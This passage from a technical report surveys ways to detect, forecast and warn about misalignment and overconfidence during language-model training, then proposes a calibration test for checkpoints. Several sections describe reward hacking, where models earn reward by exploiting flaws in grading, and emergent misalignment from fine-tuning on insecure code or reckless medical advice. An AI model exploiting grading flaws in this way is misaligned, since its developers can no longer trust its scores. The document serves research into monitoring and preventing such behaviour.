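Progress on the task might serve as a rough signal in place of a control run. Stopping once a model had learned 90% of the task would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs. In the other two, misalignment appeared before that point. Developers can also only estimate during a run what 90% of the final performance will be.

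The order of events also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. None learned 90% of the task while staying aligned.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are more relevant to overconfidence. Training on insecure code made models less truthful in 13 combinations of model and seed, and misaligned in 7. In 11 of the 13, stopping early would have preserved truthfulness with nearly all of the task learned. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost immediately, when the models had learned 5.9% and 0% of the task. These tests count false answers, so they don't show whether the models were more confident in those answers.

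### Persona vectors, weight updates and changes in style

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like the seven trait directions, these are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. One of the traits is a tendency to hallucinate, which is probably closer to overconfidence than evil or power-seeking is. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), persona vectors can predict how fine-tuning will shift a trait and flag the training examples likely to cause the shift, which would be a forecast if done before training starts.

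In their comparison, Nghiem and colleagues tested only the vector for evil, which had a false-alarm rate of 25.5%. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, only about one in 27 of its alarms would be right.

A fixed vector is also better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted the vectors at successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open model. The vectors for different traits could already be told apart at the first checkpoints, but they did not become stable until late in pretraining.

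Fierro and Roger's method uses the model's weights and requires no test prompts. It subtracts the starting weights from the current ones and measures how closely the direction of this change matches a direction known to produce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the method as a promising way to choose checkpoints automatically, but note that the evidence covers only 7-billion-parameter models.

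*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also calls that evidence preliminary. It criticizes persona vectors, weight directions and trait-space monitoring for lacking a null test, which would show how often a method reports drift when the model hasn't changed. The 12 safe runs in Nghiem and colleagues' test come close to a null test, but fine-tuning did change those models a little.

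Arnold and Lörch studied the order in which behaviour changes during fine-tuning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and gets worse last, after the changes in style and persona have peaked. A change in style could therefore be an early sign that alignment will get worse. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's style, so this sign would be useful only if harmful fine-tuning changed style in a different way.

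### A decline that most signals rated as progress

The most discouraging result comes from a small image model in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026). Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. A simulator generated the images from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, so Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how well a simple linear model recovered these numbers from the features.

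In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the encoder learned the three numbers and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned, while the training loss kept falling. Kakati tracked eleven signals that developers can compute without labels. After the decline began, eight of them looked better in the declining runs than in the stable ones.

Kakati then tested each signal with three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. The best combinations of signal and method raised a timely alarm in 9 of 26 declines. Even this count is generous, because Kakati chose those combinations after seeing the results. An alarm also counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the decline began, so some of the nine could have been late.

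Three signals each gave nine timely alarms. In the 13 runs without a decline, one gave false alarms in two, another in five, and the third in six or seven. The training loss caught only four declines.

One measure did far better, catching 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm. Kakati had computed it by mistake from groups of images that had the same energy but different shapes. Building such groups requires knowing how each image was made, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. The measure also rose during the decline, which would normally count as an improvement.

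This result doesn't transfer directly to confidence in language models. But it clearly shows that a falling loss and improving statistics can hide a decline in ability. The only reliable alarm used knowledge of the right answers.

### Fifteen steps before the reward collapsed

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small agents, gives the clearest report of an early warning. One of the agents answered questions by searching and reading over several turns. In a series of four failed experiments, the number of turns per question became erratic and spiked about fifteen steps before the reward fell. Verma recommends saving a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level.

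This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the training software can count turns as it runs. An agent's strategy could also plausibly break down before its average score falls. But Verma took the 1.5 threshold from the same runs in which the pattern appeared and calls it a rule of thumb. The chapter doesn't report how often healthy runs cross it, and an agent that learns to search more thoroughly would also take more turns.

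The four runs also failed in different ways. Verma lists one as crashed or unstable, one as out of memory and another as having learned nothing, so it isn't clear how many had a reward collapse that could be dated.

A lead of fifteen steps means little unless the start of the collapse is precisely defined. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the definition can matter. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task well. To know when it began, they added the flaw themselves, for example by giving a bonus for certain words or for self-praise in the answer.

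They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures had both crossed their thresholds, and repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds. In one run, the date ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an alarm at step 300 would have a lead time of between 1 and 143 steps, depending on the thresholds.

### Forecasting reward hacking

In six of the eight settings in the same experiments, the model learned to exploit the flaw, at points ranging from step 68 to step 478. The researchers calculated an odds ratio from only the first 60 steps, which might serve as a forecast. The ratio compares how often the rewarded feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

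| Training data | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | Step 68 |

On both datasets, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. This makes sense, because training for good answers also strengthens any habit that good answers happen to share. But the pattern is based on six runs that the researchers analysed afterwards, and calculating the ratio requires knowing what the flaw is.

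In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted when hacking would set in during held-out training runs. They trained models to solve programming problems in an environment with loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions were hacks. The rate of hacking before training wasn't enough to predict the onset, since some models that hacked more often at first took longer to reach it.

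SimHack is a simulator that leaves out the network and tracks only its behaviour. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws random outcomes from these probabilities, as the real training would draw solutions, and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ contains the probabilities and $B_t$ the outcomes drawn at step $t$. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The actual program applies the update to logits and learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real training runs.

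Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in settings such as problem order and learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

Predictions from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67 when tested on five further runs, which was worse than the simulator. This can happen because the onset varies a lot from run to run, so the median of five runs is imprecise, while the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. A developer who trains only once should still expect the actual onset to differ from the predicted median.

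Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, and the model then trained 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

SimHack needs several complete training runs, a target run that uses the same pool of problems, and a reliable way to recognize a hack. On questions with known answers, it could track confident errors instead of hacks, but it is unknown whether confident errors spread from question to question as predictably as hacks do.

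### Confidence estimators fitted on early checkpoints

Some monitors predict directly whether a model's answer is right. Fitting one takes thousands of questions with known answers, so it would help if a developer could fit it once, early in training, and keep using it. Wang and colleagues tested whether this works on pretraining checkpoints in their study of Olmo 3 and Marin.

The researchers used LoRA to teach each model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 9. For Olmo 3, they trained the LoRA weights on checkpoints from the first 30% of pretraining and tested them on checkpoints from 40% onward. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three. For comparison, they trained other estimators directly on the later checkpoints.

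The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA and a separate score for changed questions, which are those that one later checkpoint answers correctly and another answers wrongly.

| | All questions, early estimator | All questions, late estimator | Changed questions, early estimator | Changed questions, late estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
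| Olmo 3 32B | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.827 |

The early estimators did well across all questions, but much of this is because a model tends to keep getting the same questions right or wrong. Wang and colleagues also reused an early checkpoint's confidence scores for later checkpoints, without looking at the later answers. The reused scores had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 across all questions, but exactly 0.5 on questions whose answers changed. Early confidence can therefore forecast which questions a model will get right later, but not which answers will change.

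Even the scores on changed questions need a baseline, because later checkpoints are right more often. For Olmo 3 32B, a baseline that only gave later checkpoints higher confidence had an AUROC of 0.712 on these questions, better than the early estimator's 0.688. The probability the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.808 and needed no fitting.

Estimators transfer better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues fitted an estimator after 10% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, and it had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of one fitted on the finished model itself. The estimator fitted on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. The signals that an early estimator relies on apparently survive later training, which is necessary for using it as a monitor.

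But AUROC measures only ranking, so these scores don't show whether the early estimators stayed calibrated. The estimators, even those fitted on the later checkpoints, also did much worse on biomedical questions. A developer who reuses an early estimator would still need some new questions with known answers to check its calibration.

### Which claim each test supports

Detection has the best support, and SimHack provides good evidence for forecasting under narrow conditions. Early warning has the least support, because the only report of a consistent lead includes no count of false alarms, and the monitor with the best false-alarm count had a median lead of zero.

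| Test | Claim it supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues, seven directions | Detection | Needs refitting for new models and training methods |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, last safe step | None directly; shows that time to act often exists | Found in hindsight, with a control run |
| Persona vector for evil | Detection | Many false alarms |
| Fierro and Roger, weight updates | Detection, tentatively | Evidence only from 7-billion-parameter models |
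| Arnold and Lörch, order of changes | None directly; suggests style as an early sign | Harmless training changes style too |
| Kakati, signals without labels | Weak detection | Caught at most 9 of 26 declines in time |
| Verma, number of turns | Early warning, tentatively | No count of false alarms |
| Wang and colleagues, odds ratio | Forecasting, tentatively | Six runs with a known flaw |
| Deng and colleagues, SimHack | Forecasting | Same pool of problems, hacks must be detectable |
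| Wang and colleagues, early estimators | Detection of wrong answers | Measures ranking, weaker when answers change |

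## What monitoring during training could detect

No signal has yet reliably predicted overconfidence, so a developer's best option is to test for it directly and often. The test needs only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already provide both.

### What developers measure today

Two developers' reports from 2026 describe regular tests of intermediate checkpoints, but neither lists calibration among its measurements. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. *K2-Horizon* lists ten scores for its base models, all of which measure whether the output is correct or follows instructions. Yet the team already had some of the data it would need to measure calibration. It sampled 16 answers to each question in one science test and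 32 to each problem in a maths competition, so measuring the agreement between samples would have taken almost no extra computation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic tested the model's alignment throughout post-training and reports results for some earlier snapshots as well as the final one. It ran the honesty and hallucination tests only on the final snapshot, and the table of contents lists no section on calibration.

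The card's factual test gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A wrong answer loses one point whether the model's confidence was 0.55 or 0.99. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, but the score can't show whether its confidence also changed.

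Companies may of course measure more than they publish.

### A routine for each checkpoint

To read confidence the same way throughout training, a developer can use option probabilities with a fixed prompt. The routine needs four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- a main set of 5,000 questions on many topics, with answers that someone has checked independently of the training data;
- a reserve set of another 5,000, used only to confirm alarms;
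- a few hundred questions about invented people, for which no confident answer is justified;
- questions from the training data, for stages that repeat examples, to show when training accuracy pulls ahead of held-out accuracy.

For every question, the developer should save the probabilities of all the options. These are enough to calculate the following quantities:

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What a change shows |
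|---|---|---|
| High-confidence error rate | Share of all answers that are wrong at confidence 0.95 or above | More or fewer errors would pass a filter |
| Excess confident errors | Those errors minus the number that the model's confidence implies | Whether the errors come from overconfidence |
| Signed gap | Average confidence minus accuracy | General overconfidence or underconfidence |
| AUROC | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Better or worse ranking |
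| Entropy on wrong answers | Average entropy of the option probabilities | More or less certainty about mistakes |

Monitoring can detect overconfidence without an earlier checkpoint by comparing the number of wrong answers with the number expected from the model's confidence. Suppose 2,000 answers each have a confidence of at least 0.95, with an average of 0.98. A calibrated model would get about 40 of them wrong, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 60 wrong answers would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

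In pretraining, testing every 5,000 steps is a reasonable start. Fine-tuning needs a test before the first step and then after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, because Llama's calibration can get worse that quickly. In preference training, several tests per pass would show whether errors increase on later passes. In reinforcement learning, the developer can log entropy on wrong answers at every step and run the full test every 10 or 20 steps.

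The test would take little computation. If each question is 150 tokens long and the model processes it twice, with the options in a different order, a test of 5,000 questions takes 1.5 million tokens. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model processed about 20 million tokens per training step, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it in a test. One test would therefore use about 2.5% as much computation as a single training step. Testing every saved checkpoint would add about 0.01% to the run's total computation.

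Testing on reasoning problems takes far more compute. Generating eight 2,000-token solutions to each of 5,000 problems takes 80 million tokens, so a developer would have to use fewer problems or test less often.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the high-confidence error rate is $p_1$ at one checkpoint and $p_2$ at a later one, and the developer uses different questions each time. The usual standard is a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real change 80% of the time. The number of questions needed at each checkpoint is then approximately

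$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Rise in high-confidence errors | Example | Questions per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 6.1% | Mistral-7B, base model to assistant | 150 |
| 0.5% to 1% | Invented | 4,700 |
| 7.3% to 10.8% | Mistral-7B, DPO epoch 1 to epoch 8 | 1,050 |
| 7.32% to 7.84% | Mistral-7B, DPO epoch 1 to epoch 2 | 41,000 |

The Mistral figures come from Huang and colleagues' experiments. A small test can detect the jump from base model to assistant, but the start of a gradual rise is much harder to detect. Even a test with their 22,267 questions would detect a rise like the one in the second epoch only about half the time.

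Using the same questions at every checkpoint helps because many answers don't change. Let $b$ be the share of questions on which a new confident error appears and $c$ the share on which an old one disappears. The required number is then roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{b+c}{(b-c)^2}$$

Detecting the rise from 0.5% to 1% this way takes about 1,600 questions if all the old errors remain, and about 3,100 if half of them disappear and new ones replace them. If the errors at the two checkpoints are unrelated, reusing the questions doesn't help, and it takes 4,700 again.

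In the last tenth of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, 289 of 4,960 trivia answers changed from wrong to right and 249 changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the answers question by question gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. Using different questions at each checkpoint could have raised the standard error to as much as 1 point. Even with the question-by-question comparison, a gain this small could be due to chance.

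### False alarms over a whole run

A false-alarm rate of 1% per checkpoint sounds low, but a long run has many checkpoints. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tests is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The longest K2-Horizon runs had 1.1 million pretraining steps, so testing every 5,000 steps would mean 220 tests and an 89% chance of at least one false alarm. Setting a separate alarm on each of the five quantities would raise that chance further. A better approach is to choose one quantity for the alarm in advance and use the other four to interpret it.

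A stricter threshold also limits false alarms, but it requires more questions. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 tests at about 5%, the false-alarm rate per test has to be 0.05%. Detecting the rise from 0.5% to 1% with different questions at each checkpoint then takes about 11,100 questions instead of 4,700.

Using the reserve set takes fewer resources. If the main set raises an alarm, the developer repeats the comparison on the reserve set, including the earlier checkpoint. With a 1% false-alarm rate on each set, the chance of a confirmed false alarm in 100 tests is only about 1%. But a real change has to be detected on both sets, so a change that each set would catch 80% of the time is confirmed only 64% of the time.

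Two alarms in a row on the main set are weaker evidence than one confirmed alarm. If the starting checkpoint happened to make unusually few confident errors on those questions, every later checkpoint will look worse by comparison.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ECE above zero on any finite test set. If its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are ten bins, its average ECE on $N$ questions is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.10 with 100 questions, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

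The bias nearly disappears when the true gap is large. If the same model becomes overconfident by 0.10 at every confidence level, its measured ECE on 1,000 questions is also about 0.10. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found, in simulations with realistic distributions of confidence, that the bias grew as the true error shrank for every measure tested.

Keeping the number of questions constant doesn't fully solve the problem. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that how much ECE is overestimated can differ between models, and the same applies to checkpoints. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at first, with evenly spread confidences, but later gives every answer a confidence of 0.97 and gets 95% right. On 1,000 questions, its measured ECE falls on average from 0.03 to 0.02, even though it has become overconfident.

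The signed gap doesn't have this bias, because it doesn't use absolute values. With 5,000 questions and 70% accuracy, its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. But overconfidence on one topic can cancel out underconfidence on another, so developers should also calculate the gap for each topic.

Developers can estimate how much of a model's ECE is due to chance. They randomly mark each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, calculate ECE from these marks, and repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proposes a similar correction that subtracts an estimate of the bias, but describes it as a heuristic.

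*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a function that predicts whether confidence is too high or too low for each answer. For the version that averages absolute gaps, the function only has to predict the direction of the gap, not its size. Errors in direction make the estimate too low on average, so this method could miss a small gap that ordinary ECE would exaggerate.

### Blind spots

Test questions can reveal overconfidence only on the topics they cover. If a topic makes up 1% of a 5,000-question test and the model becomes confidently wrong on 40% of those questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect the 20 new errors. The questions about invented people help a little with topics the test leaves out, because they measure a general tendency to guess with confidence.

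Changes between tests can also go unnoticed. If a developer tests every 5,000 steps, there is a one in five chance that a test falls during a problem that lasts 1,000 steps. Testing more of the saved checkpoints would help, and this is practical because multiple-choice tests take little compute.

Test questions that leak into the training data make a model look better than it is. Suppose 30% of the questions leak partway through a run and the model learns their answers. If the high-confidence error rate on the other questions doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate across all the questions rises only from 1% to 1.4%. To catch this, developers can write new questions after finalizing the training data and compare the model's results on the old and new questions.

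The prompt can change what kind of mistakes a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked models to choose "(A)" to flag harmful content or "(B)" to let it through. Rewording the instructions rarely changed whether a model flagged too much or too little, but swapping the two letters reversed that tendency in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A fixed prompt keeps checkpoints comparable, but a change in a model's preference for "A" can still look like a change in its knowledge. Averaging results over both letter assignments reduces this problem.

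A measure becomes less informative once training optimizes it. A model could bring ECE close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but its AUROC would then be 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), would also help expose the problem. For such a model with 70% accuracy, it would be 0.21 instead of the ideal 0. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on the same questions is also a mild form of optimization, so the final result should come from questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

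### Can developers repair calibration afterwards?

When the developer has labelled examples of the questions that a model will face, temperature scaling can remove much of the overconfidence after training, so catching it early may be unnecessary. All six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of about 1,400 labelled examples reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

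It works much less reliably when the questions change. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted temperatures for four assistants and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions:

| | ECE, untreated | ECE, temperature from similar questions | ECE, temperature from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
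| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

For Llama and Vicuna, a temperature fitted on the wrong domain was worse than using none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which explains methods for fast classifiers, therefore recommends refitting the temperature whenever the data changes.

A single temperature also can't fix calibration errors that differ between groups of questions. In Hu's study, Llama-3.1-8B flagged most harmless content as harmful. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful content but 0.730 on harmless content. A temperature high enough to correct its confidence on the harmless content would make it underconfident on the harmful content, where it was already well calibrated.

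Temperature scaling also cannot help a model that has become worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. With two options, it changes every confidence but keeps their order, so a reviewer who checks the least confident answers would still check the same ones. OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B in Hu's tests, but its confidence was worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes. If the less confident half of the answers went to a person, the error rate on the rest would be 8.4% for Gemma, compared with 17.3% on all its answers, and 24.7% for OLMo, compared with about 32%.

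Other experiments from 2026 had similar results. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of a model trained with RLVR. The error rate among the most confident answers stayed the same, whatever share of answers the researchers accepted. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a higher temperature lowered Gemma-31B's ECE on questions about cause and effect, but AUROC hardly changed and every wrong answer stayed wrong.

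Fitting a temperature also requires known answers. For questions nobody has answered yet, developers have to use a temperature fitted on other questions and hope it transfers.

Overconfidence that a single temperature can remove isn't a good reason to interrupt training if the model will have one narrow use and labelled examples are available. But a general-purpose assistant has no single set of matching examples, and any model whose confidence becomes worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones needs a different remedy. To tell these cases apart, a developer can fit a temperature at each checkpoint on half of the main set, then record AUROC and rescaled ECE on the other half. If rescaled ECE stays low on each topic and AUROC is stable, the damage is probably repairable. If AUROC falls, it is worth acting during the run.

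### What to do after an alarm

**Stopping** training is the simplest response. It best suits short stages such as Huang and colleagues' DPO run, where nearly all the new confident errors came after the first epoch. Stopping pretraining means giving up everything the model would have learned in the rest of the run.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works when the problem doesn't recur, as with some loss spikes. The K2 Team rolled back its largest model 40 times during pretraining, 35 of them after a spike. Overconfidence from repeated data should return if training repeats the same steps, so a rollback would help only if the developer also changes something, such as the number of passes over the data. A rollback also requires an old enough checkpoint. The K2 Team deleted most of its older checkpoints to save space, so if the problem were caught late, only those kept for evaluation might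 remain.

Lowering the learning rate makes training more stable but could make overconfidence worse. K2-Horizon's largest model had only 12 loss spikes and three rollbacks during midtraining, which used a lower learning rate than pretraining for most of its steps. But in the image classifiers, calibration began to worsen just after a cut in the learning rate. Nobody has tested whether lowering the rate reduces overconfidence in a large language model. Two short runs from the same checkpoint, one with a lower rate, would show whether it does.

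**Changing the loss** addresses the cause more directly, but it can reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues' method, CALM, gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset inside the training loss. The model trains on the usual examples, while CALM adjusts the temperatures and offsets to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which don't need labels.

When the training and test domains differed, CALM reduced Llama's ECE from 0.178 to 0.105, but accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.5%. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for both models varied noticeably between random seeds. A fixed entropy penalty did worse on Mistral, with an ECE of 0.210 and an accuracy of 44.2%. When similar labelled questions were available, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models and left accuracy unchanged.

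Training for better probabilities can also weaken unrelated skills. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, taught 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, and some of the models became worse at arithmetic as a side effect. Matching a distribution is a different kind of calibration from confidence in an answer.

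A developer who changes the loss should test accuracy on other tasks and no longer rely on the quantity that the new loss optimizes. For example, adding a reward for entropy would likely raise entropy on wrong answers even if the model can't tell them from right ones. AUROC and the high-confidence error rate on the reserve set would be better evidence that the change worked.
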